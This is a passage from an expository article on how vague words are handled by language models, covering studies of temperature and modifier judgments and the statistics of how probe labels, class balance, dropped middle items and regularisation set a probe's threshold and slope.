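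The scores were also noisy, and Misra and Rayz smoothed them to see the general patterns. Anything hot should also count as at least warm, but "warm" outscored "hot" only 78% of the time with no unit and 75% in Fahrenheit, against 99% in Celsius. The Celsius scores had worse problems, such as leaning more towards "cold" than "hot" at 50°C (122°F). The scores without a unit were much closer to the Fahrenheit scores than to the Celsius ones, and Misra and Rayz suspect that the model was trained mostly on American-influenced text. Fifty degrees is chilly in Fahrenheit, so the Celsius scores may have depended on the number and very little on the unit.

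Misra and Rayz deny that entailment scores are membership degrees, because the scores are probabilities. A score of 0.713 for "hot" is the model's estimate of the probability that "entailment" is the right label, not the degree to which the room is hot. The remaining 0.287 could belong to "contradiction" or to "neutral", which would imply quite different things about the room. The scores for "warm" and "hot" also fell at extremely high temperatures, which a membership degree for "hot" should not do. Misra and Rayz therefore compared only the shapes of the curves. They also had no answer key, since nobody knows exactly whether 50°F entails "cool" or "warm".

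### When the prompt supplies the boundary

Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, tested 11 newer models on similar series, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Their dataset has over 80,000 questions in English and Chinese. In a typical question, the model is told that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, and must judge whether it follows that a 104 cm plant is very tall. The last height varies from 60 to 140 cm in steps of 2 cm. The adjective appears alone or with one of six modifiers, from "somewhat" and "slightly" up to "extremely".

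With "very" and "extremely", both people and models required taller plants. With weakening words such as "relatively", people most often accepted plants of around 110 cm, in the middle of the scale, whereas models accepted plants more often the taller they were. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to agree more closely with people, so later models would probably do better.

However, the premise largely determines the boundary. A model doesn't need to know how tall plants usually are, because it can place the boundary somewhere between the two heights in the prompt. Gao and colleagues define the expected answers in the same way, by subtracting from 120 cm a margin that depends on the modifier. Their results are therefore good evidence of how models adjust a given standard for "very" or "slightly", but poor evidence of where a model would set the threshold for "tall" without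 one.

A researcher could check this by raising both example heights by 100 cm, so that the premise describes a 220 cm plant as tall and a 180 cm plant as short. If the model's switch point also rises by 100 cm, it comes from the prompt. Deleting the examples would test the model's own standard, but it would also remove the rough comparison class they provide, so the researcher would have to specify one in another way, such as "for a sunflower".

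The comparison with people is also flawed, because the models judged one height at a time while people filled in the blanks in sentences like "A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm." People therefore had to give an upper limit, which may explain part of the difference between their answers and the models' on weakening words like "slightly." Someone who wrote "100" and "115" might still have said yes if asked whether a 130 cm plant is slightly tall. Each person's range also has sharp ends, so the smooth human curve comes from pooling many ranges, much as it did when Johnson and colleagues averaged reported thresholds for "tall."

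### Items on which people disagree

Researchers can find borderline items even without a scale by asking several people each question and keeping the questions on which they disagree. *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) uses this method with yes-or-no questions about images, such as "Is it sunny?" The questions come from the visual question answering datasets VQA and GQA and are about "sunny", "cloudy", "adult", "young", "new" and "old".

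VQA already had ten people's answers to every question, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted an item as borderline if at least one of the ten disagreed with the others. For GQA, they asked ten people to rate each item on a slider from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), and rescaled the ratings because people use sliders differently. They counted an item as borderline if its mean rating fell between 15 and 85. These rules classed 49% of the VQA items and 47% of the GQA items as borderline.

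One dissenter among ten answers is a weak sign of vagueness. If people answer 2% of clear questions wrongly by mistake, about 18% of those questions will have at least one dissenter. Requiring a dissenter can also miss borderline items. If 90% of people would say yes to a question, all ten will say yes about 35% of the time.

People may also disagree for reasons other than vagueness, either because a photograph is too blurred to show whether the sky is cloudy or because they understand the question differently. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a sharper picture or more context could settle such cases, but not vague ones. These other causes are somewhat less of a worry here because people's slider ratings were fairly close together even for items in the middle. Many people who would have disagreed on a yes-or-no answer probably agreed that the picture was an in-between case.

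Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. On the VQA questions about "sunny" with no disagreement, it was 99.67% accurate, its lowest score on the clear questions for any of the six words. On the borderline questions about "sunny", it was 69.78% accurate. It also did worse on borderline items for every other word in both datasets, except "old" in GQA.

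Some of this drop was unavoidable. If six out of ten people call a picture sunny and the correct answer is whatever the majority said, a randomly chosen person has only a 60% chance of being correct. So it is hard to say what accuracy a model with a good grasp of "sunny" should reach on borderline items.

The drop still matters for benchmarks, because the overall score depends heavily on the share of borderline items. At its accuracies for "sunny", LXMERT would score about 98% on a benchmark with 5% borderline questions and about 85% on one with 50%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that high scores on the yes-or-no questions in VQA and GQA may be partly due to a shortage of vague words.

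LXMERT's probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues sorted the pictures by people's mean rating, the ratings formed an S-shaped curve, but LXMERT's outputs stayed close to 0 or 1, and some of its outputs for borderline pictures were wrong with high confidence. It could have answered "partly cloudy" or "overcast", but it gave over 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no" on every example. An S-shaped curve fitted its outputs about as badly as it fitted random numbers, with errors roughly ten times as large as for people's ratings. This comparison favours people, since sorting the pictures by people's ratings guarantees that the human curve rises, but the sorting can't explain why LXMERT so rarely gave an intermediate probability.

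The researchers also trained probes on three text models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They paired common nouns with their dictionary definitions or with the definitions of related words, and trained the probes to tell the true statements from the false ones. People rated 96 of the statements on a slider from false to true and put some, such as "a separation is the state of lacking unity", in the middle. The best probe's outputs again clustered near 0 and 1.

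However, every statement in the probes' training data was labelled "true" or "false", and LXMERT had also been trained on examples labelled "yes" or "no". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the usual training objective pushes predictions towards the extremes. The hidden states may therefore have contained finer distinctions that the classifiers were not trained to output.

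### Items on which one person changes their answer

Asking the same person twice, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, shows whether she has a firm boundary of her own. But if she remembers her first answer, she may repeat it to be consistent, and a borderline item will look clear. A longer gap between the sessions makes this less likely but gives her more time to adopt a different standard.

Varying usage is also not the same as vagueness, although the economist Barton Lipman has proposed that a language is vague if a speaker sometimes uses one word and sometimes another for the same thing. On his definition, a speaker's language is vague if she always calls a man of 180 cm "short" and a man of 190 cm "tall", but chooses between the two words at random for a man of 185 cm.

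Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply with a counterexample from geometry. Suppose a speaker calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half. Her usage varies as it did for the man of 185 cm, but both words have exact mathematical definitions, and every square fits both.

When people choose a name for an item, as with Labov's drawings of cups and bowls, a change in their answer may not mean the item is borderline. Someone who calls a vessel a "cup" on Monday and a "mug" on Tuesday may think it is clearly both. Yes-or-no questions about one word at a time avoid this problem. The speaker would answer yes every time to "Is this square a rectangle?" and to "Is this square a rhombus?", but might well change her answer to "Is this man tall?"

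Égré and Spector also hold that a word can be vague even if its usage doesn't vary. Someone could make a habit of always calling men over 182 cm "tall", and the word would still have borderline cases. A researcher who looks only for changed answers would miss them.

Researchers can control how much a language model's answers vary. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so it will normally repeat its answer even if "yes" was only slightly more probable than "no". A higher temperature makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, on clear questions as well as borderline ones. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence that a question is borderline when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

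In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten words, including "slightly", "somewhat", "moderately", "substantially" and "drastically". The simplest prompts had the form "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation." The model responded by setting the share of time for innovation, where the shares for three tasks had to add up to 100%. Other prompts also gave the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs, including a few checks on exact numbers.

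With no current share given and a temperature of 0, the ten words produced five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in every run. "Moderately" had a lower median of 45%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" had a median of 70%. The answers broadly followed the order Tabach expected, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Raising the temperature to 0.7 spread the answers out but left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.83.

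We don't know whether people would do better, because the study has no human baseline. If people also treated "slightly" and "somewhat" as interchangeable here, the model's answers would reflect the words' ordinary meanings. Tabach devised the expected order from a standard classification of English modifiers, but only three of the ten words appear in its lists. The study also lacks a prompt with no modifier, such as "Architects should spend more time on innovation." If the model also answered 50% to that prompt, the four weak words would have had no visible effect.

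Stating the current share changed the results. When that share was 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones did. At 50% the difference was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words had a median of 80%.

Tabach reports that, in separate tests, the starting share explained 78% of the variation in the ranks of the answers and the choice of word explained 8%. This comparison exaggerates how unstable the words' meanings were, because each answer was the new share, which includes the old one. A speaker who always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would be consistent, yet the starting share would still explain most of the variation in her answers. The gap between weak and strong words shrinks as the starting share rises, which is better evidence that the model adapts the words to the room left for an increase.

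At a starting share of 89%, small differences in wording had large effects. With "moderately" and the four weaker words, the model always made a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never changed anything. "Dramatically" led to a change in one run out of 30, and "drastically" in 28. When the model made no change, its answer typically gave the reason that the shares had to add up to 100%. The differences therefore probably have more to do with that limit than with the words, although they could look like a boundary between two kinds of word.

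### The limits of output probabilities

How closely a model agrees with people can depend on how researchers get its judgments. *VAQUUM* (2025) contains 20,300 human ratings of how well statements with words such as "few" and "many" fit 1,089 images. People's ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects. For models that process images and text, agreement with these ratings differed across three ways of getting judgments, so a model that matches people under one method may not match them under the others.

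Asking the model for a number raises the same problem. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tests how the design of the rating scale affects models' scores for concepts that come in degrees, such as how toxic a comment is. The scores depended on the scale, most of all for toxicity. More reasoning effort could reduce this effect in open models. The comment stays the same when the scale changes, so a single score can't be its membership degree. The paper recommends repeating the test with other scales and, where possible, checking the scores against human labels.

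*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) proposes asking for separate values for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. For a vague statement such as "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall," it predicts high truth and moderate indeterminacy. For an unknowable fact, such as whether the number of stars in the universe is even, it predicts low truth and very high indeterminacy. Three values could therefore separate vagueness from ignorance, which a single probability can't do. But we would have to vary John's height to tell whether the values change gradually, and they may depend on the rating scale just as a single number does.

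A gradual change can also occur because a model is bad at comparing numbers. Égré and Spector contrast the vague word "tall" with the precise phrase "taller than 180 cm", and a researcher can use such a pair as a control. Suppose a model's probability for "yes" rises from 0.2 at 175 cm to 0.8 at 185 cm when asked "Is Tom tall?" If it rises just as slowly for "Is Tom taller than 180 cm?", the model probably compares numbers poorly, and we can learn little about vagueness from the first curve.

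Sharp outputs are no easier to interpret. Suppose a model's hidden state contains a score that is 0 at 180 cm and rises by 0.1 per centimetre. If the last layer multiplies the score by 50 before applying the logistic function, the probability of "yes" will be 0.007 at 179 cm and 0.993 at 181 cm. These answers look like those of a model with a crisp category, even though the score rises at the same rate at every height. A researcher has to examine the hidden states to tell the two models apart.

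## How labels and sampling set a probe's threshold

A probe reads the hidden states directly, but it has its own threshold. The training labels and the choice of items can set that threshold at a specific height even if nothing in the network changes at that height.

### Three cuts along one direction

Suppose a network records height but has no category "tall". It stores each man's height in centimetres, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, along one direction in its hidden states. The error represents the effect of everything else in the prompt on that direction. We call the stored value the reading. The data cover men from 150 to 210 cm, with equal numbers at every height.

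Three researchers train logistic probes on these hidden states. The first labels every man over 170 cm "tall", the second uses 180 cm and the third uses 190 cm. They all find the same probe direction, because height is the only information in the hidden states that is related to their labels.

| Labels cut at | Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0.34 × reading − 57.8 | 93% | 0.98 |
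| 180 cm | 0.34 × reading − 61.2 | 93% | 0.99 |
| 190 cm | 0.34 × reading − 64.6 | 93% | 0.98 |

All three probes have the same slope, 0.34 per centimetre, because it follows from the 5 cm error. They differ only in the intercept b, which puts each probe's threshold at the cut its researcher chose.

The 93% accuracy of the second researcher's probe shows that the hidden states record height to within a few centimetres. It does not show that the network itself has a boundary at 180 cm, where the probe's threshold lies, because her colleagues have equally good evidence for boundaries at 170 and 190 cm. In a real study, raters usually supply the labels, and the cutoff is wherever they happened to switch from no to yes. That cutoff is easier to overlook because nobody wrote it down.

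Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the evaluation dataset. By that standard, the claim that a network represents "tall" is incomplete until the researcher says which men she labelled tall.

### Sweeping the cut

Testing a series of cuts might show whether the network treats one height specially, which a single cut can't do. In a threshold sweep, a researcher relabels the same men at each cut, trains a new probe on those labels and plots accuracy against the cut. The table compares the network above with one whose state jumps from 0 to 1 at 180 cm. The second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

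| Labels cut at | Always the commoner label | Network that stores height | Network with a jump at 180 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 cm | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| 165 cm | 75% | 93% | 75% |
| 170 cm | 67% | 93% | 83% |
| 180 cm | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| 190 cm | 67% | 93% | 83% |
| 195 cm | 75% | 93% | 75% |
| 200 cm | 83% | 93% | 83% |

The second network does worse at 170 cm because men between 170 and 180 cm now count as tall, but the network gives them the same state as shorter men. A flat profile therefore suggests a scale, and a peak in the middle suggests that the states change most at that height.

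A peak can appear even when the state changes gradually. Suppose a state equals the earlier membership curve for an adult man plus a random error of 0.1. The curve rises from 0.03 at 170 cm to 0.97 at 190 cm. The error is equivalent to about 1 cm of height near 180 cm, but about 9 cm near 170 cm, where the curve is much flatter. Labels cut at 180 cm would therefore be much easier to recover than labels cut at 170 cm.

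The choice of items can also produce a peak. A probe makes most of its mistakes on men close to the cut, so its accuracy depends on how many such men there are. For the network that stores height, the error rate is roughly 4 cm times the share of men per centimetre near the cut. With men spread evenly over 60 cm, this gives the 7% error in the table. If everyone between 175 and 185 cm is removed, accuracy rises to about 98% for a cut at 180 cm but stays at about 92% for a cut at 165 cm. The gap in the data alone gives the profile a peak at 180 cm.

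Sampling men as they occur in a population does the reverse. If heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, accuracy is about 85% for a cut at 180 cm and 98% for one at 160 cm. Accuracy dips at 180 cm only because men are most common at that height, but a researcher who expects trouble with borderline cases could easily take the dip for a borderline region in the network.

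A flat profile can be just as misleading. If the data include nobody between 170 and 190 cm, every cut in that range produces the same labels, so accuracy is the same at each cut whatever the network does. And if 95% of the men are shorter than 165 cm, a probe that always outputs "not tall" is at least 95% accurate at every cut above 165 cm.

Correcting a probe's accuracy by subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the more common label creates a new peak. For the network that stores height, the difference is 10 percentage points at 160 cm, 27 at 170 cm and 43 at 180 cm. The peak is at 180 cm because that height divides the men into equal halves.

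Giving every cut the same kind of sample is safer. For each cut, the researcher could use only men within 15 cm of it, with equal numbers at each centimetre. The probe's accuracy on the network that stores height is then about 87% at every cut from 165 to 195 cm. On the network with a jump, it is 100% at 180 cm, 67% at 170 cm and 50% at 165 cm.

The researcher should also check that the probe direction stays the same from cut to cut, since a network could store height along a curve. Equal classes help with this check too. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) relates the similarity of two probes' directions to the AUROC that one achieves on the other's data. A term in its formula is about 25 times smaller when only 1% of the examples are positive than when the classes are equal, so the same similarity corresponds to a different AUROC. Cuts near the ends of an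 uncorrected sweep produce such unequal classes.

### How many of each class

The researcher's choice of how many positive and negative examples to include moves the threshold even if nobody changes a label. For a reading r, the odds of the label "yes" are

P(yes | r) / P(no | r) = [P(r | yes) / P(r | no)] × [P(yes) / P(no)]

The first factor on the right depends on the readings within each class. The second is the ratio of the class sizes, which the researcher controls. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so changing that ratio adds the same amount to every score, and a logistic probe fits this shift by changing b.

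The probe trained on labels cut at 180 cm, with as many men above the cut as below it, gives a reading of 180 a score of 0, or p = 0.5. Randomly discarding eight out of every nine men labelled "not tall" from the training data leaves nine positives for each negative, which adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to every score. The same reading now gets p = 0.9, and the threshold drops by 2.2 / 0.34, or about 6.5 cm, to 173.5 cm. The probe now classifies most men of 176 cm as tall, although all of them were labelled "not tall".

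Rare positives raise the threshold instead, sometimes by a lot. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) simulates this by drawing the scores of two classes from normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. When the classes are the same size, a threshold of 1 makes the fewest errors. With nine negatives for every positive, the best threshold is about 2.1, which is above the average positive score, so the most accurate probe would miss more than half of the positives.

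Most researchers train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is sensible but doesn't make 0.5 a natural boundary. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, envy, investigation and democracy, and counted the concept as present when the output was above 0.5. They had a language model write sentences with and without the concept, following the structure of sentences from old books, and had a prompted classifier label them. They kept only pairs with opposite labels so that the classes would be equal.

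They then ran the probes on stories of 32 sentences, in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences linking the paragraphs. The ratio of positive to negative sentences was 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 15 in the stories. If nothing else had changed, an output of 0.5 in a story would mean only about a 6% chance that the concept was present, and the output would have to reach about 0.94 before that chance passed 50%. Other things did change, since the probes read the stories one word at a time, so these figures are only rough.

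Statisticians can adjust a classifier's outputs for a known change in class proportions. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) mentions one such method, by Saerens and colleagues. For a vague concept, though, the correction is partly circular. To apply it to "tall", we would need to know what share of men are tall, which depends on where we set the cutoff.

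### Leaving out the middle

Researchers often drop ambiguous items because they want reliable labels. Suppose the second researcher drops every man between 170 and 190 cm. Her probe's accuracy rises from 93% to 99.8%, and its AUROC from 0.99 to almost exactly 1. The scores rise because she has removed the men the probe was most likely to misclassify, not because the network has changed.

The labels also no longer determine the threshold. If the readings had no error, any threshold between 170 and 190 cm would classify every remaining man correctly. With the 5 cm error, thresholds of 175 and 185 cm are both still 99% accurate, so it is hard to distinguish the two thresholds by testing on these men. But the choice between them determines how most men of 180 cm are classified, and none of those men are in the data.

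Some rule has to set the threshold inside the gap, and reasonable rules give different values. One rule puts it halfway between the average readings of the two classes, at 180 cm. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026), which deals with very unequal classes, fits the direction first and sets b separately. It puts the threshold four fifths of the way from the 25th percentile of the smaller class to the 95th percentile of the larger one. If most of the men in the data are in the shorter group, that is about 174 cm, ignoring the error in the readings.

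In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) left out borderline cases of "high stakes", a concept they call "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent". They wanted probes that use little compute to flag conversations in which a language model's output might lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, using artificial conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

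GPT-4o also supplied the labels. It rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence on the same scale. McKenzie and colleagues labelled ratings of 1 to 3 "low-stakes" and 8 to 10 "high-stakes". They discarded ratings of 4 to 7 and any with a confidence below 8. They filtered the evaluation data in the same way, although one appendix gives a confidence limit of 6 for those data. They then balanced each evaluation dataset so that half of it was high-stakes.

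The best probes reached a mean AUROC of over 0.91 on six datasets quite unlike the training data. This is good evidence that they can separate conversations GPT-4o rates as clearly high-stakes from ones it rates as clearly low-stakes, but it is no evidence about a conversation rated 5. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations rated 4 to 7, so a cut anywhere between 3 and 8 would have produced the same labels. They could learn more with little extra work by running the finished probes on the discarded conversations. If the probes' scores rose steadily across ratings 4 to 7, the probes would have picked up something graded, despite training only on the extremes.

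Human raters sometimes disagreed even about items that GPT-4o had labeled clearly high or low. McKenzie and colleagues had two of their own team rate each item in a sample from every evaluation dataset, then converted the ratings to "high" or "low" with a cut at 5. The two raters agreed 78% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, many of which required cultural background knowledge. A rater's verdict matched GPT-4o's label 87% of the time overall. The cut at 5 may explain part of the disagreement, because people could give ratings of 5 or 6, which GPT-4o's labels excluded. The two raters' scores differed by 1.7 points on average, enough to put many middling items on opposite sides of the cut.

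McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the cases the probe was least certain about to a larger model. They picked the conversations with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5, because the probes' outputs tended to be too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. In a dataset that is half high-stakes, the median lies roughly between the two classes. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the median would lie well inside the low-stakes group, and the rule would send harmless conversations to the larger model. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this rule for a deployed system, but their reason is that a high-stakes verdict would in practice lead to further checks.

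### Halfway between the class averages

A common choice is to put the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this with 5,000 examples per class. One advantage is that discarding negatives at random barely changes their average score, so the nine-to-one sample that lowered the logistic probe's threshold by 6.5 cm would hardly affect this threshold.

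A threshold set midway between the class averages is sensitive to extreme items. In the height example, labels cut at 170 cm give class averages of 160 and 190 cm, so the threshold is 175 cm, which is 5 cm above the researcher's cut. With labels cut at 180 cm, the threshold is also 180 cm, but adding men of 210 to 230 cm at the same density moves it to 185 cm. The probe then classifies a man of 182 cm as not tall instead of tall, even though the added men are no help in deciding whether he is tall.

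Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used this rule for one of their probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They gave four language models medical questions, each with a correct or an incorrect answer, and trained probes to tell whether the answer was correct. Medical correctness is much less vague than "tall", but the study is useful here because they tested the same probes on several kinds of text. A language model had rewritten 500 exam questions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's everyday wording, a clinician's abbreviated notes and internet slang.

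Mishra and colleagues' main probe was logistic, with a threshold of 0.5. They compared it with a probe that used a midpoint threshold, but they reported that probe's results as AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. They therefore tested how well the probe's direction carried over to new text, but not the midpoint threshold.

The main probe's AUROC averaged 0.775 on textbook prose and was about 0.10 lower on the other styles. It fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties missing from the training data, but by 0.12 on one other exam collection and 0.21 on another, where the probe was only slightly better than chance. Putting the questions from that last collection into the style of the training questions made no difference, so Mishra and colleagues suspect the drop came from the way its wrong answers were written.

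The threshold transferred between writing styles much less well than the ranking did. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' wording, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. The gap between 0.97 and 0.04 is about 6.7 in log-odds, three times the effect of the nine-to-one sample. The style of the text must have shifted the scores themselves, because the classes were balanced, with one correct and one incorrect answer to every question in each style.

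These cutoffs somewhat exaggerate how much using 0.5 hurts accuracy in practice. Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same 200 test items they used to evaluate it, so chance affected where it fell. For Llama-3-8B, switching from 0.5 to the best cutoff improved accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points in each style.

Other cases were worse, such as the probe for Gemma-3-4B on clinical notes. Its reported accuracy of 53.5% and F1 score of 0.191 (F1 penalises both missed positives and false alarms) imply that it accepted only 11 of the 100 correct answers and 4 of the 100 incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.61, so it ranked answers only somewhat better than chance, but the threshold made it reject nearly all of them.

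Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a study of probes that predict the errors of models for images and text. Training those models further mostly shifted all of a probe's scores together, so the scores kept their order but no longer matched the true probabilities.

### What AUROC repairs

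Reporting AUROC avoids many of these problems. The logistic probes trained on equal and on nine-to-one classes have the same AUROC, apart from sampling error, because they differ only in the intercept b. Always choosing the more common label also doesn't raise AUROC, since a constant score gives 0.5.

Computing AUROC still requires someone to divide the items into positive and negative. All three researchers in the height example get an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, so it gives no reason to prefer one cut to another. AUROC also depends on which items they include, since it was nearly perfect when the men of middle height were left out.

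AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. It therefore can't be used to distinguish height from degree of membership within one comparison class. The steep logistic function that made a steadily rising score look like a sharp category at 180 cm doesn't change AUROC either. An AUROC of 0.99 is compatible with a score that simply records height, one that is nearly a step function, or anything in between.

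### The cost of splitting a scale in two

Turning a continuous quantity into yes or no also discards information, and for a normal distribution we can work out how much. Let X be height in standard deviations from the mean, and let D be 1 for men above the median and −1 for men below it. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is the average of X × D, which is the average size of X regardless of sign:

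correlation(X, D) = E|X| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If a reading rises linearly with height, apart from independent noise, and the label splits the sample evenly, the reading's correlation with the label is 0.80 times its correlation with height. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.48, and the label explains only 64% (0.80²) as much of the reading's variation as height does. Unequal splits lower the 0.80 factor further, to about 0.58 if only the tallest 10% count as tall.

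Dropping the middle raises the correlation instead. With a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, removing everyone between 170 and 190 cm leaves the 32% of men furthest from the mean. The reading that correlated at 0.6 with height now correlates at 0.74 with the label. So one researcher could report 0.48 and another 0.74 for the same network, when both could have reported 0.6 by keeping the heights. This makes it hard to compare studies that treat their middle items differently.

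### When a low score gets blamed on ambiguity

Low probe accuracy might suggest that a concept has no boundary, even though high accuracy doesn't show that it has one. Sarkar and Deka (2026) offer an explanation of this kind in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, a paper mainly about distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. To see which concepts survive distillation, they trained probes on the large model, Pythia-410M, and on three of its imitators. For each of six concepts, they used 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative passages, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a passage.

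On the large model, the probes were 96% to 99% accurate for French, sports, legal text and medical text, 84% accurate for whether a passage contained code, and only 74% accurate for whether it was a question. Sarkar and Deka attribute the low accuracy on questions to "genuine ambiguity", because questions depend on "subtle token-level patterns" more than on overall meaning.

They didn't test this. They report no agreement between annotators and don't explain how they decided which passages were questions. The reason they give also has little to do with ambiguity. "Where is the station?" is clearly a question, but only a few of its tokens mark it as one. In a long passage, averaging over every token could dilute the signal from those few, and the probe would fail on clear cases. The best way to combine tokens seems to depend on the concept. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes that averaged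 over all tokens did well on high-stakes conversations, while probes that used only the last token did consistently badly.

Ambiguous passages probably don't explain all of the probe's errors. If the probe classified every clear passage correctly and the labels on ambiguous passages were coin flips, 52% of the passages would have to be ambiguous to bring accuracy down to 74%. Some passages are borderline questions, such as "I wonder whether he's coming", but they seem unlikely to make up half of a sample of ordinary text.

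The imitator models scored between 75% and 77% on the same concept. With about 800 test passages, a difference of that size could be chance. It also doesn't favour either explanation, because noisy labels would limit every model equally, and so could averaging over tokens.

Sarkar and Deka could test whether ambiguity causes the probe's mistakes by asking several people to label a few hundred of the passages. If it does, people should often disagree, and the mistakes should fall mainly on the passages they disagree about. If people agree on nearly all the passages, the cause is the original labels, the averaging or the model. Training a second probe on the highest score of any single token, instead of the average, would help to show whether averaging is the cause.

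## What the slope of a probe's output does and does not show

A probe's output may rise from 0 to 1 over a few millimetres of height or over 30 centimetres. The slope depends partly on how the researcher trained the probe, how precisely the hidden states record height, and how much the labellers disagreed. A steep rise is therefore not enough to show that the model's concept is crisp, nor a gentle rise that it is graded.

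### Penalties on large weights

Suppose a network stores height without error, and a researcher trains a logistic probe on just two men, one of 175 cm labelled "no" and one of 185 cm labelled "yes". By symmetry the threshold is 180 cm, so training only has to find the slope k in

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(height − 180)))

Training minimises a loss, which is −ln(p) for a man labelled "yes" and −ln(1 − p) for a man labelled "no". The loss here is ln(1 + e^(−5k)) for each man, which is 0.079 when k is 0.5, 0.0067 when k is 1 and 0.000045 when k is 2. A larger k always gives a smaller loss, so there is no best slope. If training continued forever, k would grow towards infinity and the output would approach a step at 180 cm. The same happens with any number of men if a linear score separates the two labels perfectly.

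Researchers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights, a form of regularisation. A common choice is (λ/2)k², where the researcher sets λ. The best slope is then finite and satisfies λk = 5 / (1 + e^(5k)).

| λ | Slope per cm | Distance over which p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | p for a man of 182 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 28 cm | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 10 cm | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 4 cm | 0.92 |
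| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2 cm | 0.98 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

The hidden states and labels are the same in every row. Stopping training early also keeps the slope finite. In this example, with a fixed step size and no penalty, each tenfold increase in the number of training steps eventually adds about 0.46 to the slope.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the hidden states. Suppose a later layer stores the same heights in numbers ten times as large. The probe can then produce the same slope with a weight a tenth the size, which makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. With λ at 1 for both layers, the slope would be 0.46 per centimetre in the earlier layer and 1.2 in the later one, and a researcher might conclude that the concept gets crisper from one layer to the next. Rescaling each layer's readings to the same standard deviation would remove the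 difference.

Perfect separation is common because hidden states have so many entries. A linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries can usually separate 4,000 training examples however they are labelled, even by coin toss. Without a penalty on large weights, the slope of a probe trained on coin-toss labels would grow without limit, even though those labels have no relation to the hidden states. Testing the probe on new examples would reveal the problem, because its accuracy would be about 50%.

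If the two classes overlap, the slope is finite even without a penalty, because a steeper curve would assign high confidence to some wrong labels. This is why the network that stored height with a 5 cm error gave a slope of 0.34 per centimetre wherever the researcher put the cut. A network with a 1 cm error would give a slope of about 1.7 per centimetre. It would store height more precisely, but neither network has a category "tall".

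### Annotators with private thresholds

Disagreement among annotators flattens the curve in the same way. Suppose the network again stores height exactly, and each annotator has a sharp private threshold for "tall". If the thresholds are normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, as in the example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, then 16%, 50% and 84% of annotators again say yes at 175, 180 and 185 cm. The encyclopedia traces this kind of model to the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 called questions about words like "heap" "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

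A logistic probe trained on these annotators' individual verdicts has a slope of about 0.34 per centimetre. It would have the same slope if the annotators all agreed and the network's error had a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the annotators disagree and the network also has this error, the variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 cm, and the slope falls to 0.24.

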